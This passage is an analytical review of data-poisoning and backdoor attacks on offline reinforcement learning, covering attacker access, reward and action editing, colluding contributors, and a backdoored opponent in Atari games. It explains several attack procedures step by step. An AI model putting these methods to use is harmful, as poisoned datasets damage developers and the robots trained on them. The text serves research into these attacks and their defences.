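Data access covers both reading rows and changing them. Because anyone can download a public dataset, a contributor to an open collection can usually read nearly everything other people have uploaded but cannot edit it.

| Who | Can read | Can edit other people's rows | Can add rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor to a public pool | Everything published so far | No | Yes |
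| Contributor to a private pool | Own rows only | No | Yes |
| Processor | Everything in the sources used | Yes, in the processor's own copy | Yes |
| Host | Every stored file | Yes | Yes |

A processor can make wide-ranging changes to its copy of a dataset but has to persuade developers to use that copy. A host can alter the copy that everyone already downloads, though people with older downloads could notice the difference. Even when a pool is public, a contributor cannot read everything a developer will train on, because the developer may add private data and others may upload more later.

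*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses a dishonest outside supplier as its example, but its attacker can alter any reward in the dataset within a budget. This level of access fits a supplier who provides all of the data, not one contributor among hundreds.

Statisticians have drawn these distinctions more carefully. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, start with n honest data points and give the attacker a budget η. Depending on the model, the attacker may do one of the following:

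- add up to ηn/(1 − η) points, which then make up a share η of the enlarged dataset;
- remove up to ηn points;
- replace up to ηn points with anything at all.

With a million rows and η = 1%, that means adding 10,101 rows, or removing or replacing 10,000.

Adaptive attackers see the actual sample before they act, while oblivious attackers know only the distribution it comes from. When attackers can only add points, a developer can provably cancel most of the advantage of seeing the sample by collecting more data than necessary, letting the attacker corrupt it, and training on a random subset. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves a similar result for attackers who can only remove points.

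Seeing the data can still help an attacker when data is scarce. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) finds that a developer needs substantially more samples to test a distribution's mean against an adaptive attacker than against an oblivious one. This is compatible with the equivalence proofs because they allow the developer to collect much more data, while the mean-testing result concerns exactly how much is necessary.

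This theory applies only loosely to robot recordings because it assumes independent data points, and each row of a trajectory depends on the row before. Even an oblivious attacker knows what honest data looks like in general. A contributor who owns the same model of robot as everyone else might know nearly that much without reading any files.

Counting changes can also hide these differences. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) counts an addition, a deletion and an alteration as one change each. That makes sense for a defence that has to cover all three, but the count gives little information about who could carry out the attack.

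They separate poisoning during recording, which they count in trajectories, from editing afterwards, which they count in transitions. A false value during recording can affect everything that follows in the episode, while a later edit changes only the chosen rows. The share of data that counts as poisoned depends heavily on the unit. The medium Half-Cheetah file has 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps, so an editor who alters one step in every trajectory has changed 0.1% of the transitions but 100% of the trajectories. A contributor who replaces ten whole trajectories has changed 1% of both.

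### What the attacker lost

To test partial access, Zhou and colleagues chose consecutive steps at random from the Walker2D dataset and restricted the attacker to those steps. The attack used raw data, and the victim was a CQL agent with a return of 3,132 on clean data. The table shows its return after poisoning.

| Poisoning rate, ρ | Magnitude, η | Whole dataset | 20% access | 10% access | 5% access | 1% access |
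|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | 438 | 604 | 665 | 725 | 952 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 361 | 530 | 564 | 680 | 905 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 299 | 433 | 527 | 620 | 723 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 322 | 489 | 541 | 637 | 856 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 213 | 438 | 478 | 542 | 737 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 184 | 384 | 402 | 499 | 622 |

At the usual settings, in the top row, the loss falls from 86% with full access to 81%, 79%, 77% and 70% as access shrinks. Cutting access by 99% reduces the loss by only 16 percentage points. The poisoned agent's return more than doubles, from 438 to 952, but the agent still walks very badly.

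An attacker with less access can compensate by making larger changes. With 5% access and η = 0.25, the return is 620, close to the 604 that an attacker with 20% access achieves at η = 0.05. With 1% access and η = 0.25, the return is 723, close to the 725 for 5% access at η = 0.05. In these two comparisons, making the changes five times as large has about the same effect as having four or five times as much access.

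This makes the attack easier to detect. For a walker whose fastest joint turns at 4 radians per second, η = 0.25 would allow a torso at a true height of 1.21 m to be recorded at 0.25 m or 2.2 m.

Zhou and colleagues also write that an attacker with access to 1% of the data achieves 86% of the effect of full access. This figure appears in the same summary as a claim about changes of 5%, but it seems to come from the results for η = 0.25, where dividing the rounded losses gives 77/90, or 86%. Using the returns themselves gives 85%. At η = 0.05, the attacker with 1% access lowers the return by 2,180 and the attacker with full access lowers it by 2,694, a ratio of 81%. Across all six rows of the table, the ratio lies between 80% and 85%, so 86% is a slight overestimate.

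### How many rows did the attack change?

It matters much more what the poisoning rate, ρ, is a percentage of. The table includes results for ρ = 5% with 1% access. Those results are impossible if ρ is always a percentage of the whole dataset, because 5% of a million steps is 50,000 and an attacker with 1% access can reach only 10,000.

If the attacker had altered every row within reach and stopped there, ρ = 1% and ρ = 5% would be the same attack whenever access was 1%, since either rate would use up the slice. But the returns at the two rates differ by 96 to 168 points, always in the direction expected from more poisoning. Different random slices could explain these differences, but all three would have to fall in that direction by chance.

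More likely, ρ is a percentage of only the data the attacker can reach. An attacker with 1% access and ρ = 1% would then alter about 100 of the 10,000 steps within reach. This is an inference from the table, because Zhou and colleagues don't give the number of altered rows. Another meaning is possible, since they write that ρ determines which of the rarest patterns to select but don't specify exactly what it is a percentage of.

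If ρ does count the slice, some entries in the table involve the same number of altered steps but different access:

| Access | ρ | Steps altered | Return at η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 1% | 10,000 | 438 |
| 20% | 5% | 10,000 | 489 |
| 5% | 1% | 500 | 725 |
| 1% | 5% | 500 | 856 |
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 952 |

An attacker who can choose from more of the dataset's steps does moderately more damage while altering the same number of them. The number altered seems to matter little, since altering 100 steps does about four-fifths as much damage as altering 10,000.

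That would be an extraordinary result. The attack would have reduced the return by 70% by changing 100 steps, which is 0.01% of the data and a hundredth of the headline rate. Those steps cover less than one second of walking in a file that holds just over two hours. CQL learns from random batches, which contained 256 rows in these experiments, so only about one batch in 40 would include an altered row.

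Zhou and colleagues' result is also hard to reconcile with other evidence. Qiu and colleagues altered 10,000 randomly chosen Walker2D rows in a harmful direction, at ten times the nominal magnitude Zhou and colleagues used, and the CQL agent lost 43%. Zhou and colleagues choose their rows instead of sampling them at random, but their attack does much more damage with a hundredth as many altered rows.

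The coverage explanation doesn't account for it either. Suppose a useful pattern occurs 500 times, spread evenly through the full dataset. A 1% slice contains about five of those occurrences, so an attacker who erases them all reduces coverage of the pattern by about 1%. An attacker could do more harm if the slice happened to contain nearly all the examples of something vital, but a random slice rarely would.

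The differences between entries might also be small because something that happened to every poisoned file did damage of its own, such as an error in how the software saved the altered data. This would cause large losses that barely depended on access, rate or magnitude. Other experiments by Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation, because attacks on randomly chosen sequences were weaker. But those experiments gave the attacker access to the whole dataset, and nobody seems to have reported the simplest control, which is to run the file through the same software without altering any rows.

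A better experiment would fix the number of altered steps at 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and vary the size of the slice separately. It would report the exact number of rows changed, use several random slices, and train several agents on each. The controls would include an unaltered file saved by the attack software, a file with random noise in 100 rows, and a file with 100 rows deleted. If altering 100 chosen steps still cut the return by 70% and the controls had no effect, a small contributor would be far more dangerous than the headline result suggests. Until somebody runs this experiment, the partial-access table is stronger evidence that the attack kept working in Zhou and colleagues' set-up than that 100 false steps can ruin an agent.

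### Why a slice gives a poor picture of rarity

CSDPC requires the attacker to know which behaviour is rare in the dataset. An attacker who sees only part of the data has to guess this from that part, and a consecutive slice is a particularly bad sample.

The invented driving log from earlier has 10,000 sequences, 40 of which show the car braking before a right turn. A 1% slice has 100 sequences. If the attacker drew them independently, there would be a 67% chance (0.996¹⁰⁰) that none of them showed this pattern. In that case the attacker can't target the pattern for erasure, and instead uses the budget on whatever happens to be uncommon in the slice.

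The attacker is more likely to misjudge which kinds of driving are rare if the slice was recorded consecutively, because neighbouring steps come from the same stretch of road. A slice from a motorway might contain no sharp bends, and an ordinary lane change would look rare. In a slice from a mountain road, braking for bends would look common and long straight stretches rare. The attacker might then use the poisoning budget to alter straight driving, which the developer's agent can learn from thousands of other rows.

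The same happens with robots. Suppose a walking robot stumbles and recovers in 5% of episodes, and the attacker's slice covers ten episodes. No slice of that size can show the true rate. There is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the ten episodes includes a stumble, and if one does, the rate in the slice is 10%, twice the true rate.

An attacker who sees only a slice of the data will judge common behaviour more accurately than rare behaviour. CSDPC needs to identify both, because it moves rare patterns towards common ones, and steady walking will dominate almost any slice. This may be part of the reason the attack weakens slowly as the slice shrinks, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how well the patterns chosen from a slice matched the rarest ones in the full dataset.

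A contributor to a public pool could avoid the problem by downloading the whole dataset and counting patterns across it. Such an attacker could therefore read more of the data than the experiment allows, but could not overwrite honest rows, as the experiment permits.

### What choosing from the whole dataset is worth

Qiu and colleagues' experiments give a separate estimate of how much an attacker gains by being free to choose which rows to alter. In each case below, the attacker altered 1% of the Walker2D data at a nominal magnitude of 0.5, in a direction estimated to be harmful. The cases differ only in whether the attacker picked rows at random or chose those with the highest TD errors in the dataset.

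| Algorithm | Clean return | Random rows | Highest TD errors | Loss, random | Loss, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 2,129 | 929 | 43% | 75% |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 1,653 | 652 | 45% | 78% |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 1,524 | 565 | 45% | 80% |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,587 | 1,291 | 11% | 27% |

Choosing which rows to poison, instead of picking them at random, increased the loss by three-quarters or more for every algorithm. An attacker confined to a small slice would cause a loss between those of the random and selective attackers, since some rows in any slice are better targets than others. But the random attacker still uses a trained model to work out harmful directions, so we can't infer from this comparison how an attacker who had read none of the data would do.

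Targeting rows with high TD errors could even backfire when the attacker made many small changes. When the attacker altered 10% of the rows at a magnitude of 0.05, the IQL agent's return was 1,715 with targeted rows but 1,564 with random ones. The best rows to alter against one algorithm may therefore be poor choices against another.

A closer precedent comes from image classification. In *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out that backdoor research usually assumes the victim gets all the training data from one source, which the attacker controls. They consider a victim who combines several sources. The attacker may have only a limited number of images, images from only some classes, or images from a different domain, such as photographs in another style.

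Established attacks became weaker under each restriction. The first left the attacker with fewer poisoned images, but the limits on class and domain weakened the attacks even when the number of poisoned images stayed the same. In one test, the victim's honest data came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, and the attacker's data came from ImageNet, a different collection. The trigger worked less often on CIFAR-10 images as the share of poisoned images from ImageNet increased.

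Li and colleagues think this happens because the network learns the trigger together with the ordinary features of the images that carried it, so the trigger works less well on images without those features. In support of this, an attack that blended a whole picture into the image weakened more than one that added a distinct 2 × 2 patch.

A robot contributor would probably face a similar problem. Someone who records one arm in one kitchen might plant false behaviour that an agent shows only in similar kitchens. Zhou and colleagues don't test this, because every slice of their Walker2D file records the same simulated robot under the same policy. In Li and colleagues' terms, Zhou and colleagues limit how much data the attacker can reach, but not its domain.

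Li and colleagues also found that an attacker can partly make up for data they cannot read by using a public model. They used CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, in place of a model trained on the victim's data. In some settings, this more than doubled the effectiveness of existing attacks.

### Adding rows instead of replacing them

Most contributors can only add rows, so they cannot erase rare patterns from the dataset, which is the main idea behind CSDPC. They can only add enough other data to make those patterns a smaller share of the total.

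The mathematics sets a strict limit on this. Let μ(s, a) be the share of honest data that has state s and action a. After the attacker adds rows that make up a share η of the enlarged dataset, the new share is

(1 − η) · μ(s, a) + η · (the pair's share of the added rows)

which is at least (1 − η) · μ(s, a). The concentrability coefficient C, which measures the worst gap in coverage, can therefore rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − η). With η = 1%, that is an increase of about 1%. To halve the share of a rare pattern in a file of a million rows, a contributor would have to add another million rows.

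A contributor who can only add rows has to do harm through their content. This is easiest where there is little honest data. Suppose ten honest rows show that braking in a certain situation earns a reward of 1. If the attacker adds 100 similar rows with a reward of 0, the average falls to 0.09, though those rows would make up only 0.01% of a file of a million. An attacker who can edit existing rows has an easier job, because changing the ten honest rows brings the average to 0 and leaves no evidence to contradict it. When rows are only added, the honest ones remain, so a developer who looked at that part of the file would find very different rewards for similar situations.

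Gong and colleagues compared adding and replacing when they designed BAFFLE. The table shows the average loss in normal performance over nine algorithms, at a poisoning rate of 10% and with no trigger present.

| Task | Replacing honest rows | Adding rows |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Walker2D | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| Carla-Lane | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The difference averaged 0.9% across all the poisoning rates tested. On Walker2D, adding rows did more harm to normal performance even though it keeps all the honest data, which suggests that some of these differences are chance.

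Gong and colleagues replaced rows rather than adding them, partly to keep the dataset's size unchanged. That makes sense for someone tampering with a well-known file, such as one of D4RL's, but a pool that accepts new uploads normally grows.

The comparison also omits how badly agents perform with the trigger, which matters most to the attacker. It measures only how well they perform without it. Gong and colleagues measured the triggered losses only for agents trained on data with replaced rows. A backdoor should survive the change of method fairly well, because the honest data has few or no examples of the trigger and so cannot outweigh the false ones. This prediction could be tested with the agents that Gong and colleagues had already trained.

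No equivalent test exists for CSDPC. An experiment in which the attacker could read the whole Walker2D file, but change it only by adding trajectories, would represent an ordinary contributor better than any entry in the partial-access table.

### Several contributors acting together

Contributors can combine what they read and what they upload, so ten people who each control 1% of a dataset together control 10%. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, increasing access from 1% to 10% lowered the CQL agent's return from 952 to 665. The group might do slightly more damage than that, because ten slices from different parts of the dataset would represent rare behaviour better than one long slice.

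Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, prove a general result about such groups. The attacker controls k of m data providers, and each corrupted provider's data may differ from honest data by at most p, on a scale where 0 means identical in distribution and 1 means completely different. They show that some attack can always raise the trained model's error on a chosen input by an amount proportional to

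p · k/m

provided that the model already had some chance of error. Ten providers who each distort a tenth of their data therefore have the same guaranteed effect as one who distorts everything. A group can divide the work so that no single upload looks very strange.

The attack does not need false labels. When a corrupted provider's turn comes, the attacker draws an honest example, simulates how the rest of training might go, and usually discards the example and draws again if the resulting model is good. Someone contributing robot data could do something similar by recording many genuine episodes and uploading only the misleading ones. Checks for false records would find nothing wrong because every row would be true.

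The damage the theorem guarantees is small. Suppose the attacker controls ten of 100 providers, and the model would otherwise get a particular input wrong 20% of the time. The formula behind the theorem gives an increase of about 0.8 percentage points (0.1 × 0.16/2, where 0.16 is the variance of an outcome that occurs 20% of the time). This minimum holds for any learning method, and attacks on particular methods can do far more damage. The theorem also covers only predictions, not agents whose errors build up over an episode.

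*Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) directly studies colluding data providers in offline reinforcement learning. A share α of the m providers may coordinate and send anything they like. The developer knows which provider sent each row, which greatly restricts the attackers.

To see why, consider estimating one average, such as the reward for an action. If each provider sends n rows and individual rewards have a spread of σ, the best achievable errors, ignoring constants and logarithms, are

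- without knowing the sources: σ · (α + 1/√(mn));
- knowing the sources: (σ/√n) · (α + 1/√m).

With 100 providers, ten of them malicious, 100 rows per provider and σ = 1, the two figures are 0.11 and 0.02. More data per provider barely reduces the first, because the attackers' share stays at 10%, but it brings the second towards zero. Honest providers' averages draw closer together as they record more, so a colluder has to stay close to them to avoid standing out, and can then do little harm.

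The guarantee for Chen and colleagues' offline algorithm holds as long as fewer than a third of the providers are malicious. Attackers can still do harm within that limit, and they again have the most influence over rare behaviour. The algorithm makes an estimate for a state and action only if at least 2αm + 1 providers (21 in this example) have recorded them. If only five honest providers recorded how to recover from a stumble, the algorithm treats recovery as unknown.

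The guarantee assumes a small, countable set of states, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether it extends to neural networks. It also assumes that honest providers all record the same environment. In a pool of home-made robot recordings, honest providers' averages would differ because people have different robot arms, cameras and tables, so a colluder's average could differ too without standing out.

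Finally, a limit on the share of malicious providers means little if one person can pose as many providers. The LeRobot community pool has 235 contributors. Someone who opened 118 new accounts and got an upload from each into the pool would control just over a third of the contributors, however few rows those accounts supplied.

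## How much must the attacker know about the developer's training?

An attacker can do serious damage without knowing which algorithm the developer will use. Most published attacks instead assume that the attacker knows the data very well and can train models on it. The table lists the assumptions researchers make about the attacker, from strongest to weakest.

| Assumption | What the attacker works with |
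|---|---|
| Known algorithm | The exact procedure that turns the file into a policy |
| Surrogate model | A model trained on the same data, which may differ from the developer's |
| Unknown algorithm | A general idea of how offline algorithms behave |
| No reward labels | Recorded states and actions only |
| Ordinary behaviour only | Actions that any participant could take, with no access to the developer's data |

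The order is rough, because an attack that drops one requirement often adds another. For example, an attacker who has no rewards may need expert recordings instead.

### What a contributor can find out

A contributor uploads data before anyone decides to train on it. The file may attract no users, or dozens of developers with different algorithms, some perhaps invented after the upload. Developers also choose their own settings and train on their own machines. In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gumaste and Singh add that developers have no interest in revealing their algorithm to an attacker.

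The attacker can still make a good guess at the developer's algorithm and settings. A few algorithms, such as CQL and IQL, are common, and popular libraries supply standard settings for them. For community robot data, behavioural cloning is the most likely choice. Since one file can reach many developers, an attacker may also prefer an attack that does moderate harm to most algorithms over one that works perfectly against a single algorithm.

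The attack by Ma and colleagues requires the attacker to know the learner's exact procedure. *COPA* notes that they built attacks for two specific learners, and in early 2022 it described algorithm-independent poisoning of offline data as an open problem. BAFFLE, which appeared later that year, planted backdoors in agents trained with nine algorithms.

### Training a stand-in

The attacker can use a surrogate to help choose which rows to alter, which direction to push them in, and which bad actions to insert. The attack transfers if it also works on a developer's model that differs from the surrogate.

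Only the stronger version of CSDPC, which groups rows by learned features instead of raw data, needs a surrogate. An attacker can't be sure of training the same kind of agent as the developer, so Zhou and colleagues also tested features from a network that didn't match the developer's algorithm, AWAC. Altering 1% of the Walker2D data using these features cut the AWAC agent's return by 85%.

This shows that the attack can work despite a mismatch, but not how much the mismatch weakens it. Zhou and colleagues don't report how AWAC performs when the features match, or when the attacker uses raw data. On the same task, the other four algorithms lost 90% to 93% with learned features and 84% to 91% with raw data. The mismatched surrogate may therefore have added little to what the attacker could have done without a surrogate.

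CS-GBA uses its surrogate to pick rows and to find bad actions. Zhao and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, meaning the attacker can't see the developer's model. But their abstract refers to the victim's own value network, while their method section describes a proxy trained on the whole clean dataset. The table shows how much return the agents lost when 5% of the rows were altered and the trigger appeared every 10 steps.

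| Task | CQL | IQL | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 87% | 90% | 82% |
| Half-Cheetah | 39% | 49% | 29% |
| Hopper | 98% | 97% | 48% |

Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether one poisoned file per task produced all three results or whether they trained a new proxy to match each victim. The attack transfers well if they reused one file, but the table doesn't measure transfer if they trained a new proxy each time.

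They do show how much the attack can depend on ranking the rows well. Against CQL on Walker2D, the triggered return was 452 when they poisoned the 5% of rows with the highest TD errors, 1,580 when they poisoned the next 5%, and 2,972 when they picked rows at random. An attacker whose surrogate ranked the rows slightly wrongly might lose much of the effect. When the trigger appeared every 20 steps, though, the choice of rows hardly mattered, and the return was 3,166 for the top rows and 3,290 for random ones.

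Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that the developer's algorithm can matter a lot. When they altered 1% of the Walker2D rows at a magnitude of 0.5, Global Budget Allocation reduced the returns of CQL, BCQ and BEAR agents by 82% to 85%, but those of an IQL agent by only 33%. Their formula for the TD error uses the highest-valued next action, even if it isn't in the dataset, while IQL never evaluates actions outside the dataset. The attack may therefore have concentrated on rows that matter less to IQL, or IQL may just be harder to damage in this way. Computing the TD errors with a surrogate trained with IQL would help to separate the two explanations, but Qiu and colleagues don't report which algorithm they used for theirs.

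Finding bad actions may take less knowledge than finding the rows that matter most to an unknown learner. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who knows nothing about the developer's algorithm or settings, but trains a deliberately weak agent on just 10% of a public dataset and copies its actions. Their experiments use a separate victim configuration for each combination of task and algorithm, so they don't claim that the attack transfers to any algorithm.

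*State Backdoor* (2026) also provides some evidence from larger robot models. It describes a backdoor in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The attacker uses a surrogate to search for a trigger. Changing the surrogate shifted both the attack's success rate and the robot's success rate at its normal task by less than 5%.

### The policy contrast attack

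The policy contrast attack, from Xu and colleagues, finds good and bad policies that the dataset covers, then alters the rewards so that the good policies look bad and the bad ones look good.

If Δᵢ is the change to the reward in row i, the attacker has two budgets:

- per point, |Δᵢ| ≤ B for every row;
- in total, Σ|Δᵢ| ≤ C.

With B = 2 and C = 100, for example, the attacker could change 50 rewards by 2 each or 200 rewards by 0.5 each.

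No attack can work against every algorithm, since one that ignores the dataset and always outputs the same good policy would be immune. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that the developer's algorithm is cautious and competent. Whatever rewards it receives, it finds a policy whose return is within a small amount δ of the best supported policy's return, where a supported policy is roughly one that stays within the recorded behaviour.

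This assumption lets the attacker predict the outcome without knowing the algorithm. Editing the rewards is equivalent to recording the same states and actions in a world with a different reward function. The supported policies are the same as before, but their apparent returns change. Let J(π) be a policy's true return and Ĵ(π) its return under the false rewards. To push the learned policy's true return below some value V, the attacker needs a bad policy π₁, with J(π₁) < V, that satisfies

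Ĵ(π₁) > Ĵ(π₂) + δ, for every supported policy π₂ with J(π₂) ≥ V

If this holds, every good policy has an apparent return more than δ below the best, so the learner won't choose one.

Suppose the bad policy truly earns 20, a good one earns 100, and δ is 5. The attacker has to shift their returns by more than 85 relative to each other. Raising the bad policy's apparent return by 45 and lowering the good one's by 41 would do it, since 65 is more than 59 + 5. The difficulty is that the attacker must beat every good policy the data support, and there may be a great many. The attack approximates this in four steps:

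1. Flip the sign of every reward and train an agent, which learns a bad policy.
2. Train on the true rewards to find a good policy. Then lower the rewards for actions similar to that policy's and train again to find a different good policy. The experiments use five rounds.
3. Raise the reward wherever the recorded action is close to what the bad policy would do, with larger increases for closer actions.
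4. Wherever the recorded action is close to what any of the good policies would do, replace the reward with a fixed low value. If the action is also close to the bad policy's, raise the reward instead.

The theorem describes what a successful attack must achieve, but there is no proof that these steps achieve it within the budgets. A supporting result shows that no policy that differs from all five good ones in every state can beat the last good policy by more than δ. It doesn't cover a policy that matches a good one in only some states. Xu and colleagues also accept that real algorithms may not strictly satisfy their assumption, so the case for the attack rests mostly on experiments.

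### What the attack did to different algorithms

In the main experiments, the attacker and the developer always use different algorithms, which makes them a fairer test of transfer than most. The per-point budget B is twice the largest reward in the dataset, and the total budget C is the amount of change needed to flip the sign of a random 30% of the rewards. Scores are averaged over five runs and use the D4RL scale, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The replay datasets contain everything the robot did while learning, including its early failures.

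| Dataset | Developer's algorithm | Clean data | Random 30% flipped | Policy contrast | All rewards flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, medium-expert | TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| Half-Cheetah, replay | IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2D, medium | CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2D, replay | IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
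| Hopper, replay | CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

The policy contrast attack lowered the total score by 32%, about twice as much as random flipping did. But the individual losses ranged from 11% to 64%, and the attack was the most damaging in only four of the six cases. Xu and colleagues also adapted two attacks from online learning. One of them, which promotes a randomly chosen policy, cut the score on the Half-Cheetah replay data to 1.7, while the policy contrast attack cut it only to 37.8. The policy contrast attack works against several algorithms that the attacker doesn't know, but it isn't reliably the most damaging attack against any of them.

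In another experiment, Xu and colleagues poisoned the Hopper medium-expert data and trained agents with TD3+BC, CQL, AWAC and ReBRAC, an algorithm related to TD3+BC. All four did worse than on clean data, but AWAC held up much better than the others, in contrast to its 85% loss when Zhou and colleagues altered states and actions. A plausible reason is that AWAC imitates the recorded actions and uses rewards only to weight them, so false rewards can change the weights but can't add new actions to the dataset.

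This is part of a more general limit on attackers who change only rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2023) reports that offline algorithms often learn good policies even when the rewards are zero everywhere or have the wrong sign. A cautious algorithm favours staying within the recorded behaviour for as long as possible, so if most of that behaviour is competent, most of the policies it might learn are too. The last column of the table fits this explanation. Flipping every reward lowered the Walker2D score by only 17% on the medium data but wiped it out on the replay data, which include many more bad examples. The two results come from different algorithms, so the data may not account for the whole difference.

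The budget is also very large. Flipping a reward changes it by twice its size, so flipping 30% of them requires a total change of about 60% of the combined size of all the rewards in the file. The attack still worked when Xu and colleagues cut C by a third. It did slightly more damage when they halved B, apparently because spreading the same total over more rows affected more policies. They did not test rates near the 1% common in other work.

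They limit the changes to avoid suspicion but don't test any detector. A range check might catch a reward that moves by up to twice the largest honest value. The fourth step writes the same low number into every row it changes, so counting repeated rewards might expose those rows too.

The attack by Xu and colleagues does not require knowledge of the developer's algorithm, but the attacker needs the full dataset, which the paper lists as a limitation.

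### When the data have no rewards

An attacker can't calculate TD errors or alter rewards when the demonstrations have no rewards. The Shapley Action-Poisoning Attack (SAPA), by He and colleagues, uses only states and actions to choose which actions to replace.

The attacker trains a scoring function to use in place of rewards. The function learns to tell expert actions from the actions in the target dataset, and gives high scores to actions that look like an expert's. SAPA then divides the credit for an episode among its actions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's earnings among its members. Each member receives the average amount they add to the total by joining, taken over every order in which the team could assemble.

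In an invented episode with two actions, the expected score is 2 before we know either action, 5 if we know only the first, 3 if we know only the second, and 10 if we know both. The first action adds 3 if we learn it first (5 − 2) and 7 if we learn it last (10 − 3), so its Shapley value is the average, 5. The second adds either 1 or 5, so its value is 3. SAPA would target the first action, and a separate network trained on the recorded data would generate a replacement.

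An exact calculation for one action in a 1,000-step episode would involve 2⁹⁹⁹ combinations of the other actions, so He et al. must use an approximation, which their three-page paper doesn't explain. The table shows some of their results on medium-expert data. The Decision Transformer predicts actions from past experience and a target return. The third column of scores comes from an attack that uses the true rewards to help pick actions.

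| Task and algorithm | Clean data | Random actions replaced | Chosen using rewards | SAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, CQL | 106.8 | 31.5 | 26.5 | 23.4 |
| Hopper, IQL | 97.4 | 32.3 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Walker2D, IQL | 109.9 | 62.4 | 27.1 | 25.7 |
| Walker2D, Decision Transformer | 107.7 | 53.7 | 29.7 | 27.6 |

An attacker without rewards seems to do about as much damage as one with them. SAPA did slightly more damage than the reward-based method in five of the six cases that He and colleagues report, though the gaps are generally smaller than the error ranges.

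But ranking the actions doesn't always help much either. For CQL on Hopper, replacing randomly chosen actions achieved 90% of SAPA's effect, though the ranking mattered much more on Walker2D. Random replacement working so well would be unsurprising if He and colleagues replaced a large share of the actions, but the poisoning rate is missing, and a longer version of the paper that might give it doesn't seem to be available.

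SAPA also requires a small dataset of expert behaviour, of unstated size. Such data is easy to find for a benchmark robot but perhaps not for an unusual machine. All the algorithms in the published results use rewards or returns, so the developer has information that the attacker lacks. This could happen if someone uploads unlabelled recordings and the developer adds rewards later. More commonly, a developer trains on demonstrations with behavioural cloning, which He and colleagues list among their targets but give no results for.

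### Influence through ordinary behaviour

The weakest attacker can only take part in the task and can't edit any data. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, the Supply-Chain Backdoor (SCAB). A developer downloads a ready-made opponent and trains an agent against it. The opponent makes only legal moves, but it has learned to play in a way that gives the agent a bad habit.

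In the Atari game Pong, the opponent usually plays to win. Now and then it stands still for four steps, which is the trigger. It then uses a small network to infer the developer's agent's moves from the screen, with over 99.5% accuracy. If the agent also stands still for four steps, the opponent starts missing the ball on purpose, so the agent learns that standing still after the trigger earns points. Once the opponent has given away enough points, it goes back to playing normally. In Boxing, the opponent gives away points by moving its head into the agent's fist.

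The attacker prepares all of this without knowing the developer's algorithm. Liu and colleagues tested two standard online algorithms, PPO and DQN, each with two types of network. The convolutional network (CNN) takes the last ten frames as input, while the recurrent network (LSTM) also retains information from earlier ones. The table gives selected results, with triggers injected at a rate of 3% during training. The last two columns show the agent's return when an opponent spends 10% or 30% of its time on the trigger.

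| Game and training | Triggers that worked | Return, no trigger | Return, 10% | Return, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, PPO, LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround, PPO, LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Pong, PPO, LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing, PPO, CNN | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Pong, DQN, CNN | 31.4% | 13.0 | 10.6 | 8.6 |

The abstract's figures, a peak success rate of over 90% and an 80% fall in returns, come from the settings most favourable to the attack. Across the 12 combinations in the main results, the success rate ranged from 31% to 91%, and returns fell by over 80% only when the opponent spent 30% of its time on the trigger. The attack needs no knowledge of the algorithm, but its success depends heavily on the developer's choice of network. Liu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's vulnerability to its better memory, which helps it connect the bad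 habit with points that arrive later.

The 3%, which the abstract calls "data corruption", is the chance that the opponent starts a trigger, so it isn't comparable with a poisoning rate either. Each trigger lasts four steps. If that chance applies at every step of normal play, as the published algorithm indicates, about one step in ten belongs to a trigger, and the opponent spends additional steps deliberately losing.

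The attack is also easier to notice in some cases than in others. For Pong with PPO and a CNN, the 3% rate lowered the agent's return without a trigger from 18.9 to 15.3. A 1% rate barely changed that return, and the attack succeeded almost as often (33.4% of the time, compared with 34.4%). Liu and colleagues see no noticeable differences in the training statistics at the 1% rate, but in their results for Surround, the average episode grew from 1,241 steps to 1,837. A developer who had never trained against an honest opponent would have no reason to find the longer episodes odd.

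Unlike Ma and colleagues' reward editor, an attacker who can influence the learner only through another agent's behaviour cannot be certain of success. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that success is not always possible in this setting, and that even determining whether it is possible is computationally hard.

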